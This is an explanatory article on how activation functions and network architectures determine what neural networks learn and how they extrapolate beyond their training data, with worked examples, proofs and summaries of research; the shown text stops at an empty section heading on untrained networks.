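# How architecture and activation functions shape what neural networks generalise to

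## Background: activation functions, architectures and why data alone do not fix what is learned

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Many functions match any finite set of examples but can differ on all other inputs, so a good fit doesn't determine what the network will do on new inputs. Two design choices that engineers make before training help determine this. One is the activation function, or nonlinearity, which is the nonlinear function each unit applies to its summed input. The other is the architecture, meaning how the units are wired and which operations connect them.

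### Units, layers and training

A unit multiplies each number in its input $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies the activation function $g$ to the sum. A layer is a set of units with the same input. If each row of a matrix $W$ holds one unit's weights and a vector $b$ holds the constants, the layer computes $h = g(Wx + b)$. In a deep network, the output $h$ of one layer is the input of the next.

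Training begins from random weights. A loss function scores how far the outputs lie from the correct answers, and calculus gives its gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a small step downhill,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $\ell$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate. Practical versions compute each step from a small random batch of examples, which is why the method usually goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent.

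Without $g$, depth buys nothing. Two layers that lack a nonlinearity compute

$$W_2(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2W_1)x + (W_2b_1 + b_2).$$

Without an activation function between them, two layers are equivalent to a single linear map plus a constant, because the product of two matrices is another matrix. The same is true of any number of layers. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, call such a network a "deep linear classifier". For example, if the first layer computes $h = 2x + 1$ and the second computes $3h - 4$, together they give $6x - 1$, a straight line. If a function between them replaces negative numbers with zero, the result is flat at $-4$ up to $x = -0.5$ and then rises with slope 6. In a plain stack of layers, every bend in the final function comes from the activation function, so its shape is an obvious place to look for differences in what networks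 learn.

### Activation functions

The table gives the common formulas and their values at three inputs. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below $x$. SwiGLU takes two inputs, both set to $x$ here.

| Name | Formula | At −1 | At 1 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Tanh | $(e^x - e^{-x})/(e^x + e^{-x})$ | −0.76 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
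| ReLU | $\max(0, x)$ | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| GELU | $x\,\Phi(x)$ | −0.16 | 0.84 | 10.00 |
| SiLU | $x\,\sigma(x)$ | −0.27 | 0.73 | 10.00 |
| Squared ReLU | $\max(0, x)^2$ | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| SwiGLU | $x\,\sigma(x) \cdot x$ | 0.27 | 0.73 | 100 |

The sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped and level off at both ends, where the slope, and so the gradient used in training, is nearly zero. ReLU (rectified linear unit) has slope 1 for every positive input, and Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) say in *Searching for Activation Functions* that this makes deep ReLU networks easier to train. According to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), ReLU still dominates in convolutional networks, largely because it sets many outputs to exactly zero. Sigmoids are now used mostly as gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that scale another signal, and tanh is still used inside recurrent networks such as the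 LSTM (long short-term memory).

GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) and SiLU (sigmoid linear unit) are smooth functions similar to ReLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel derived GELU as the average output of a random switch that passes the input $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)$ and otherwise outputs zero. Both functions dip below zero for modest negative inputs, GELU to about −0.17 and SiLU to about −0.28, and return towards zero as the input becomes more negative. SiLU is the $\beta = 1$ case of the Swish family, $x\,\sigma(\beta x)$, which Ramachandran and colleagues found by automated search. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the straight line $x/2$, and a very large $\beta$ gives something close to ReLU. At $\beta = 1.702$ Swish closely approximates GELU, so swapping GELU for SiLU in an experiment is a much smaller change than swapping either for tanh.

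Squared ReLU came out of another automated search, by So, Mańke and colleagues (2021), in *Primer*. It is zero for negative inputs, like ReLU, but its output quadruples when a positive input doubles. SwiGLU is a different sort of object, since it is a whole layer. A gated linear unit (GLU) computes two linear maps of the same input, puts one of them through a nonlinearity and multiplies the results element by element. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several nonlinearities in that place, and SwiGLU is the version with Swish:

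$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(x) = \mathrm{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV.$$

The second matrix $V$ adds weights, so Shazeer cut the hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison fair. Replacing ReLU with SwiGLU therefore changes the layer's width and structure as well as its activation function. Scores improved, but Shazeer offered no explanation.

Language models have adopted these functions roughly in order. The original transformer used ReLU, while BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, according to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026). *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated variant today, used in open models such as Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral. Some models with published designs use other functions. Google's Gemma 3 uses an approximate GELU, according to *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), and the NVIDIA model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025)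 uses squared ReLU.

A working model can also differ from the textbook formula for its activation function. SwiGLU grows quadratically, which *PowLU* (2026) identifies as a threat to stable training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports limiting this growth by clamping SwiGLU's linear branch to the range from −10 to 10 and capping its gate branch at 10. The product of the two branches then cannot exceed 100 in magnitude, so the layer levels off for very large inputs, where the unclamped formula would keep growing.

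### Architectures

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of layers in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, with a separate weight for each connection. This wiring does not encode which pixels of an image are neighbours. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) rates its built-in assumptions as very weak.

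A convolutional network slides one small set of weights, the kernel, across the image. Each unit sees only a small neighbourhood (locality), and every neighbourhood gets the same weights (weight sharing). An MLP could compute anything a convolutional network computes, but *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out that training is very unlikely to find such a solution unless the designer imposes these constraints. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, isolated the effect of sharing. They trained two networks to imitate a fixed convolutional network that reads $P$ positions. Both networks had the same small neighbourhoods, but one used a single kernel throughout and the other used a separate kernel at each position. When the positions were uncorrelated, both followed the same learning curve, but the network with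 the shared kernel moved along it exactly $P$ times faster.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step, it uses the same rule to update its hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers, based on the old state and the new item. Any past information it needs later has to fit into that state. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* that this design pushes training towards step-by-step solutions, which carry over from one sequence length to another.

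A transformer alternates two operations. Attention gives each position a weighted mix of information from other positions (in a language model, from itself and all earlier ones), with weights that depend on the content. A small feed-forward network, which contains the activation function, then processes each position separately, using the same parameters for all of them. Because attention connects distant positions as directly as near ones, the model can draw on all earlier positions at every step instead of carrying a running summary.

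State-space models return to the fixed-size state but update it linearly, in the basic form $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$. Some versions let $A$ depend on the current input. State-space models' memory use stays constant as the text gets longer, while attention's grows with every item. This is why NVIDIA uses mostly state-space layers in the model family that *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) presents. However, state-space models are worse at exact recall. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) cites a result that two-layer transformers can copy strings of exponential length, while models with a fixed-size state cannot.

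Large models also mix architectures. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion weights and combines attention with layers of Mamba, a state-space design. The company followed it in October 2026 with two smaller hybrids, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

### Data that fit more than one rule

Suppose a network is trained to label pictures "yes" or "no", and every yes is a red circle and every no is a blue square. The rules "red means yes" and "circle means yes" both fit the training set perfectly, and they still will however many more pictures of these two kinds are added. A red square would distinguish the two rules, because the first labels it yes and the second labels it no.

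A single unit with no nonlinearity shows how the starting weights can determine what is learned from the same data. Let $c$ be 1 for red and 0 for blue, let $s$ be 1 for a circle and 0 for a square, and let the output be $w_c c + w_s s + b$. The unit is trained on red circles, with a target of 1 for yes, and blue squares, with a target of 0 for no. It fits these perfectly whenever $b = 0$ and $w_c + w_s = 1$, which leaves infinitely many solutions, and each gives a red square the output $w_c$. Both inputs are 1 for a red circle and 0 for a blue square, so each gradient step changes the two weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. If training starts from $w_c = 0.6$ and $w_s = 0$, it reaches zero loss at 0.8 and 0.2, and the red square scores 0.8, a yes. If the starting values are swapped, training also reaches zero loss, but the red square scores 0.2, a no.

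Wiring can also affect how much the unit relies on each signal. If both weights start at zero but a fixed connection doubles the colour signal before it reaches the unit, colour again contributes 0.8 of the answer after training, because the larger signal receives the larger gradient.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to learn one function rather than another when both fit the training data. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, warn against using the two terms interchangeably, since simplicity is only one aspect of inductive bias.

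A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but not in general. In the picture task, colour is the shortcut if the designers meant to label circles, and shape is the shortcut if they meant to label red things. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the intended rule cannot be identified from them. Further red circles and blue squares from the same source are in-distribution inputs, and both rules score perfectly on a test made of them. The red square is out-of-distribution because that source never produces it.

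With numerical inputs, going out of distribution often means leaving the range covered in training, and prediction there is called extrapolation. For instance, *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues, 2026) trains networks on inputs between 0 and 0.5 and tests them on inputs between 0.5 and 1. The educational site AISafety.info gives an everyday example in which someone logs how energetic they feel for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines in both directions. The curve is decent between the points, but far beyond them it predicts that energy falls without limit. More data can't fix this, because real energy levels go up and down, while this method always continues in a straight line beyond the data.

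No inductive bias suits every task. In his no-free-lunch theorem of 1996, David Wolpert proved that all learners have the same accuracy on inputs outside the training set when averaged equally over every possible way of labelling the inputs. For example, the picture task leaves two combinations unlabelled, the red square and the blue circle, and there are four ways to label them. Any prediction for either one is right in two of the four, so every learner averages one right answer out of two.

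The theorem's conclusion depends on weighting all possible labellings equally. Nearly all labellings of a large set of inputs are patternless, as if someone had tossed a coin for each input, whereas photographs and English text have structure. For example, a cat that moves three pixels to the left is still a cat. Architectures can therefore differ in how well they do on real data, and generalisation there need not be luck, but any advantage must come from a match between the learner's bias and the data. Teney and colleagues add that a preference for simple functions can be sound on average and still be wrong for a particular task.

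To see which function a network has learned, researchers often pick tasks where they know the true rule and can list every input. A common choice is modular addition, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number $m$, as hours on a clock do at 12, so 9 + 5 = 2 when $m = 12$. For $n$ numbers, the answer is $y = (x_1 + \dots + x_n) \bmod m$. With two numbers and $m = 100$ there are 10,000 sums, and researchers train the network on some and test it on the rest. Networks trained this way sometimes show grokking, in which accuracy on the training sums reaches 100% early but accuracy on the held-out sums stays poor for a long time before jumping. The network fits the same training data with different functions before and after the jump, so the red-square problem can arise within a single training run.

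### Other sources of inductive bias

Starting weights determined the outcome in the red-square case, but other factors besides the activation function and architecture also matter. Battaglia and colleagues list weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random units during training), normalisation, data augmentation, the training curriculum and the optimiser (the variant of gradient descent used). Teney and colleagues add the loss function. Weight decay and dropout are forms of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. To attribute a difference to the activation function, an experimenter has to hold all these factors fixed. The experimenter also has to repeat runs with different random seeds, because the seed usually sets both the initial weights and the order of the data, and either can change the outcome.

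Holding training settings fixed does not always make a comparison between networks fair. Ramachandran and colleagues found that Swish networks work well with a slightly lower learning rate than ReLU networks, so giving both the same rate may handicap one of them. Mori and Weber found a stronger example when they made the positions in their inputs correlated and the labels noisy. At equal learning rates, the network with separate kernels settled at the lower error. When they tuned each network's rate to the length of training, the convolutional network had the lower error in long runs.

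Finished commercial models are even weaker evidence. DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Nano use different activation functions, but they also differ in architecture, size and training data, and any of these differences could explain a difference in their behaviour.

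## Proofs: what each nonlinearity does far from the training data

In a network's input space, the points $tu$ trace a ray from the origin in the direction $u$ as the number $t$ grows from zero. Far enough along this ray, the output of a trained network with fixed weights depends mainly on what the activation function does with very large inputs. For a plain stack of layers, the proof takes only a few lines.

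### Along a ray

In a ReLU network, a first-layer unit with weights $w$ and constant $b$ receives the sum $t(w \cdot u) + b$ for an input $tu$. Once $t$ exceeds $|b|/|w \cdot u|$, this sum stops changing sign, so the unit either always outputs zero or always passes the sum on unchanged. Its output is therefore a straight line in $t$. (If $w \cdot u$ is zero, the output is constant, so this still holds.) Each second-layer unit receives a weighted sum of these straight lines, which is also a straight line and eventually stops changing sign. The same argument applies to each later layer, so beyond some finite distance the whole network computes $\alpha t + \beta$. The slope $\alpha$ can differ from one direction to another.

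*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a geometric version. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and applies one linear map, plus a constant, in each. A ray can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it, so it eventually stays in one region.

In a tanh network, the first-layer outputs approach 1 or −1 instead. Every later layer therefore receives sums that approach fixed numbers, and the final output levels off. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove both limits for any fixed depth and width. They add that the same reasoning covers functions that approach ReLU or tanh at large inputs, such as Swish. For tanh and sigmoid networks with a single input, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why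 Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that the output approaches a constant exponentially fast. But the constants in their bound depend on the weights, so the output can still change a good deal just outside the training range.

A sine unit $\sin(wx + b)$ keeps oscillating however far $x$ is from the training data. It repeats whenever $x$ grows by $2\pi/w$, because that adds a full turn to the angle. A weighted sum of sine units stays bounded, and it also repeats if the units' periods have a common multiple.

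A GELU network can diverge on both sides of the training data, even though a single GELU unit approaches a rising line on the right and zero on the left. A negative input weight mirrors the unit so that it grows to the left, and a trained network usually has units with both positive and negative weights. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured a GELU network and found that it diverged on both sides.

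### Four fits to the same three points

Consider a network with two ReLU units,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

It outputs 0, 1 and 4 at $x = 0$, 1 and 2, exactly matching $x^2$. Beyond $x = 1$ both units are on, so $f(x) = x + 2(x-1) = 3x - 2$. At $x = 10$ this gives 28, while $x^2$ is 100. Small networks with other activation functions can pass through the same three points and then go elsewhere. (The cosine in the table is a sine unit shifted by a quarter turn.)

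| Activation | A function through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) | At 3 | At 10 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 7 | 28 | 298 |
| Tanh | $4 + 4.243\tanh(0.881(x-2))$ | 7.00 | 8.24 | 8.24 |
| Sine | $2 - 2\cos(\pi x/2) - \sin(\pi x/2)$ | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Squared ReLU | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2$ | 9 | 100 | 10,000 |

More training points between 0 and 2 would improve the ReLU fit there but would barely help at $x = 10$. Between two fitted points a distance $h$ apart, the error of a straight line is at most $h^2/8$ times the largest second derivative. For $x^2$ with $h = 1$, this bound is 0.25, and halving $h$ divides it by four. But even if the network fitted $x^2$ perfectly up to $x = 2$, its slope there would be 4, and continuing along that line would give 36 at $x = 10$, where $x^2$ is 100.

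Rocha and colleagues fitted $x^2$ with ReLU networks of twelve units. Going from 5 to 150 training points cut the error inside the training range from 0.399 to 0.052. The networks used only 12 bends instead of 10, so most of the gain came from placing the bends better.

Squared ReLU does well in the table only because the target is a square. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) pairs $\sin(x)$ with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial to show that no single continuation can be right for both. The two differ by less than 0.01 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but at $2\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. A network with sine units might continue the sine correctly, but it would then have to fail on the polynomial.

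The table's functions are hand-built, but trained networks diverge in much the same way. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) trained ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks on two years of data on how far ground settles under a load. All three fitted the data to within about 2 to 3 millimetres. Over the years up to year 10, the ReLU network's prediction kept growing in a straight line, while the tanh and sigmoid predictions levelled off and missed in the opposite direction.

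### Confidence far from the data

A classifier computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}}.$$

In a ReLU classifier, every class score eventually becomes a straight line as the input moves away from the origin along a ray. The class whose score has the largest slope ends up with a probability that tends to 1. For example, if two classes have scores $0.3t$ and $0.1t$ at distance $t$ from the origin, the leading class has probability 0.73 at $t = 5$ and 0.99995 at $t = 50$, even though the second input is ten times as far away and may resemble nothing in the training set.

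Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes within a region. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only delays the effect, because the gap between them still grows without limit. They contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored points. Far from those points, such a network gives every class nearly the same probability. A tanh classifier's scores level off, so its confidence settles below 1, though possibly close to it.

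The theorem assumes that inputs can grow indefinitely, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found high-confidence predictions on images unrelated to the training classes. They reduced the problem by training networks to assign equal probabilities to all classes on noise images, without changing the activation function or architecture. Training can therefore partly offset the default tendency toward high confidence, at least within a bounded range of inputs.

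### The kernel view of training

For any fixed weights, a ReLU network's output follows a straight line once the input moves far enough in one direction, but this result doesn't determine where the line begins or what slope training gives it. To study training, theorists often use extremely wide networks, because these behave like a method that predicts using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs.

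Suppose gradient descent corrects the network's answer at a training input $x'$. The step changes the weights, and this also moves the output at every other input $x$, by an amount proportional to

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x').$$

This quantity, the neural tangent kernel, is large when a correction at $x'$ carries over strongly to $x$. In an ordinary network it changes as the weights change. In the limit of infinite width, with suitably scaled random starting weights and very small steps, it stays fixed throughout training. Averaged over random starts, the trained network then predicts

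$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the numbers $a_i$ take whatever values make the training answers come out right. The activation function influences the result only through $K$.

The single linear unit in the red-square example is a convenient illustration because its kernel is fixed at any width. The kernel is $K = cc' + ss' + 1$, where $c$ stands for colour and $s$ for shape. The red square has similarity 2 to the red circle and 1 to the blue square. Fitting the two training answers requires $a = 0.5$ for the red circle and $-0.5$ for the blue square, so from zero starting weights the red square scores $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, halfway between the two training answers. A fixed connection that doubles the colour signal changes which inputs count as similar. The kernel becomes $4cc' + ss' + 1$, and the same calculation gives 0.8, in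 agreement with the earlier result.

### How soon the straight line begins

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the kernel limit to derive how quickly ReLU networks become linear. For a two-layer network trained with squared loss, the slope along a ray comes within $\epsilon$ of its final value at a distance of order $1/\epsilon$. The paper also tests finite networks of various depths and widths by fitting straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation, so in practice the predictions become nearly linear almost as soon as the data end.

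This rules out most curved targets. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which bends at the origin but is straight along every ray from it.

Even for linear targets, the favourable case, successful extrapolation depends on the training data. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, a two-layer ReLU network in the kernel limit learns a linear function everywhere, provided the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. A linear model needs only examples in which every input varies independently. The ReLU network can bend, so data on one side of the origin don't determine its slope on the other. When Xu and colleagues kept some inputs always negative in training, or held one constant, the extrapolation error became much larger. They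 connect this to image collections in which camels appear only in deserts, where some combinations of features are missing, as the red square was.

In their tests of other activation functions, extrapolation again depended on whether the activation matched the target. Tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target if the training range was wide enough. The match can also depend on depth. Two-layer networks with the activation $x^2$ extrapolated quadratic targets, but four-layer ones did not, because each further layer squares again and raises the degree of the polynomial.

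### Putting the nonlinearity into the wiring

If ReLU networks extrapolate only in straight lines, it is puzzling that some networks built from ReLU parts work well on much larger problems than they trained on. Graph neural networks are the main example. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. The network keeps a list of numbers for each node and updates it repeatedly. In each update, it applies the same small MLP to the node's list paired with each neighbour's list, then combines the results, usually by adding them.

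Take the task of finding the shortest route from a starting town. The classic Bellman-Ford algorithm updates the best known distance $d(i)$ to each town $i$ by

$$d_{\text{new}}(i) = \min_j \left[ d(j) + w(j, i) \right],$$

where $j$ runs over the neighbours and $w(j, i)$ is the length of the road between them. If the network combines its neighbours' results by taking the minimum, the MLP only has to learn the sum inside the brackets. That sum is linear, so a ReLU MLP can continue it correctly to longer roads and larger distances. If the network adds the results instead, the MLP has to imitate the minimum by itself, which requires a nonlinear function.

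Xu and colleagues tested this on finding shortest paths and on finding the largest number of edges at any node. In both tasks, networks with the right minimum or maximum built in extrapolated much better than networks that summed. The difference was smaller inside the training range, where an MLP can approximate the missing operation, so an ordinary test set would have understated it. For the edge-counting task, they proved that the network with the maximum built in learns the true function in the kernel limit, provided the training graphs are varied enough. Training only on rings, where every node has two edges, violates that condition.

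The nonlinearity can also be built into the inputs. In an experiment on bodies moving under gravity, the network received each neighbour's mass multiplied by its displacement and divided by the cube of its distance. The network already had the masses and positions, so this added no information, but it left only a nearly linear step to learn, and extrapolation improved. All of these gains depended on a designer who knew which operation the task needed.

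### Smoothness at zero and spectral bias

The activation function's behaviour at large inputs determines what a network does far from the training data. Nearer the data, the kernel limit suggests that the function's smoothness at zero matters instead.

In *Beyond ReLU*, Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025) study activation functions that are infinitely smooth everywhere except possibly at zero. They define the smoothness $s$ as the lowest order of derivative that jumps at zero. For ReLU, $s = 1$, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. For squared ReLU, $s = 2$, because its slope is continuous but its second derivative jumps. GELU, SiLU, tanh and the sigmoid have no jump at any order, so $s$ is infinite.

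Their theorem concerns inputs on a sphere, where any function is a sum of waves of different frequencies. The kernel assigns each frequency $k$ an eigenvalue, a number that sets how quickly training removes the error at that frequency. In the standard cases, such as networks with bias terms, the theorem gives three outcomes:

- If $s$ is finite and at least 1, the eigenvalue falls like $k^{-(d+2s-1)}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the sphere. On an ordinary sphere, with $d = 2$, doubling the frequency eventually divides the eigenvalue by 8 for ReLU and by 32 for squared ReLU.
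- If $s$ is infinite and the activation is not a polynomial, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of $k$ but never reach zero.
- If the activation is a polynomial, only finitely many eigenvalues are nonzero, and the network can represent only polynomials up to a degree that grows exponentially with depth.

This sorts activation functions differently from their behaviour along a ray. ReLU and GELU look alike and both grow in straight lines, yet they fall into different classes. GELU and tanh share the infinitely smooth class, though one grows and the other levels off. (The class is broad, and the theorem does not show that their kernels are equivalent.)

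Falling eigenvalues also explain spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies first. The error at a frequency with eigenvalue $\mu$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-\eta\mu\tau}$ after $\tau$ steps of size $\eta$, so a frequency with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller takes 100 times longer to learn. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) showed this by training ReLU networks on sums of ten waves. The networks learned the low frequencies first even when the high ones had up to ten times the amplitude. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derived a learning time proportional to $k^2$, which agrees with the formula above for ReLU on a circle, where $d = 1$. It also found that two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms cannot learn odd frequencies above the first, however long they train.

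Spectral bias is a kind of simplicity bias in which simpler means lower in frequency. If a slowly varying function and a rapidly varying one both fit the data, gradient descent tends to reach the slowly varying one first. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) gives evidence for it beyond toy problems, in image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, changes that raised test accuracy tended to give functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies close to the examples of each class. Holzmüller and Schölpple suggest, based on the kernel limit, that changing the smoothness of the activation function can alter spectral bias, and that networks with smoother activation functions can train more slowly. They did not test either claim on trained networks of practical size.

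### Sine units and modular addition

Modular addition punishes the wrong nonlinearity particularly hard, because the answer keeps cycling as the sum grows. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, prove that two sine units are enough to add any number of terms. Let $S$ be the ordinary sum and $m$ the number at which it wraps round. Their first unit computes $\sin(2\pi S/m)$, and the second, with a bias of a quarter turn, computes $\cos(2\pi S/m)$. The output layer then gives each possible answer $q$ the score

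$$\sin\frac{2\pi q}{m}\sin\frac{2\pi S}{m} + \cos\frac{2\pi q}{m}\cos\frac{2\pi S}{m} = \cos\frac{2\pi(S-q)}{m},$$

which equals 1 for the right answer and is smaller for every other. On a clock with $m = 12$, the sum 9 + 5 = 14 corresponds to 420 degrees, the same angle as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87.

Without biases, two sine units still suffice for any one fixed number of terms. To handle every number of terms without biases, Huang and Li's construction uses $(m-1)/2$ units, rounded down. The construction gives the wrong answer on a fraction $1/m$ of inputs if $m$ is odd and $2/m$ if $m$ is even.

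ReLU networks without biases have two proven limits. To add $n$ terms modulo $m$ exactly, the network needs at least $(n - m)/(m + 2)$ hidden units, because each unit contributes only one bend and the correct answer keeps changing as the sum rises. This bound is fairly weak, requiring only 8 units for 811 terms and $m = 97$. The second limit is more serious. No such network, however wide, can be exactly right for two input lengths that leave different remainders when divided by $m$. The inputs are counts of how often each number occurs, and without biases, scaling all the counts scales all the output scores equally, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same. The network must therefore give "two ones" and "three ones" the same answer, although the sums are 2 and 3.

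Biases would break that scaling argument, but a ReLU network would still fail on long enough inputs. Adding more ones moves the input along a ray, so every score eventually changes linearly with the number of ones. Barring ties, one answer has the highest score from some length on, while the correct answer keeps cycling.

Huang and Li also bound how many examples learning requires. For a sine network of constant width that fits its training data, the number grows in proportion to $m$, up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the minimum for any learner that treats all labels alike. For two-layer networks in general, including those with ReLU and SiLU, the bound is proportional to $m$ times the width, so sine's advantage in this result is that it needs so few units. For very wide sine networks, they prove a separate bound that does not grow with width, provided the correct answer outscores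 the others by a large enough margin relative to the size of the output weights. The matching ReLU bound worsens exponentially with the number of terms, but Huang and Li attribute this to their proof technique, and trained ReLU networks had much better margins than the proof assumes.

Huang and Li trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units on sums of 2 to 19 terms. Given enough data, the sine networks were perfect on those lengths and nearly perfect on sums of up to 811 terms. The ReLU networks struggled even on the training lengths and fell to chance on longer sums. In a one-layer transformer that added three numbers, sine again needed fewer examples than ReLU or GELU. That test kept the length fixed, so it did not measure length extrapolation.

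Ziyin and colleagues argue that sine units are hard to train because shifting a unit's input by a full turn gives the same output, which creates infinitely many local minima. On CIFAR-10, their sine network did about as well as a tanh network and worse than ReLU. They proposed a compromise called Snake, $x + \sin^2(ax)/a$, which rises steadily with a ripple on top. Snake roughly matched ReLU on CIFAR-10 and could also continue a sine wave beyond its training range. Continuing a wave also requires an accurate frequency, since a 1% error puts the network half a cycle out after 50 cycles.

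### SwiGLU, normalisation and deployed models

Current language models use layers with squared ReLU or SwiGLU, which grow quadratically. By the ray argument, the output of one such layer can therefore grow like $t^2$ along a ray, and that of two in a row like $t^4$.

Transformers don't normally stack these layers directly, though. They first normalise the input, for example by dividing it by its root-mean-square size:

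$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{(h_1^2 + \dots + h_n^2)/n}}.$$

Normalisation turns both (3, 4) and (300, 400) into about (0.85, 1.13), so the next layer gives the same output for both. *Hista and Numca* (2026) notes that SwiGLU's slope is unbounded over all inputs but bounded on any bounded set. With fixed weights, normalisation keeps SwiGLU's inputs within such a set. Large weights can still produce large values, and *PowLU* reports such outliers in the training of language models with SwiGLU.

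Normalisation changes plain ReLU networks too. If the hidden values along a ray approach $\alpha t + \beta$, dividing by their size leaves only the direction of $\alpha$ as $t$ grows, so everything after the normalisation levels off. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a stronger result for infinitely wide networks. If the network has one normalisation layer anywhere, its average trained output stays within a bound that depends on the training set and holds for every input. Without a normalisation layer, some training sets make the average output grow without limit. The guarantee relies on gradient descent from random weights, because no single bound covers all the weight settings that minimise the training loss.

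They also trained finite ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units on sine, linear and quadratic data. Outside the training data, the plain networks continued the trend at its edge, while those with a normalisation layer soon flattened out, wherever the layer was placed. Flat predictions are safer than exploding ones, but they were wrong on the linear data, where the plain network extrapolated correctly. Adding normalisation can therefore reverse the prediction one would make from the activation function alone.

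*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found, across several datasets and kinds of shift, that predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was often close to the best single answer a model could give if it ignored its input. This doesn't contradict the growth theorems, because realistic changes of input need not follow a ray. A blurred or unfamiliar image, for example, is not a training image multiplied by a large number.

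The main results differ in how far their assumptions lie from a deployed model:

| Result | Depth | Width | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU becomes linear, tanh constant (Ziyin and colleagues) | Any | Any | Fixed weights, no normalisation |
| ReLU confidence tends to 1 (Hein and colleagues) | Any | Any | Unbounded inputs, no normalisation |
| ReLU is nearly linear close to the data (Xu and colleagues) | Two layers | Infinite | Squared loss, no normalisation |
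| Smoothness at zero sets the kernel (Holzmüller and Schölpple) | Any | Infinite | Inputs on a sphere, fully connected layers |
| Sine beats ReLU at modular addition (Huang and Li) | Two layers | Finite | Inputs are counts, ReLU without biases |

Infinite width is a serious idealisation because the kernel never changes, so the network cannot develop new internal features during training as real networks do. Holzmüller and Schölpple also show that for ReLU and other activations of finite smoothness, every depth gives an equivalent space of functions, so the kernel limit cannot account for the practical benefits of depth. Furthermore, a language model never receives an input far out along a ray, because its inputs are tokens, pieces of text from a fixed list, and each enters as one of a finite set of learned vectors. The length of the text or the combination of tokens can go beyond the training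 range, but in those cases the network's architecture matters at least as much as how its activation function behaves at large positive or negative values.

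## Untrained networks: how much preference for simple functions is built in

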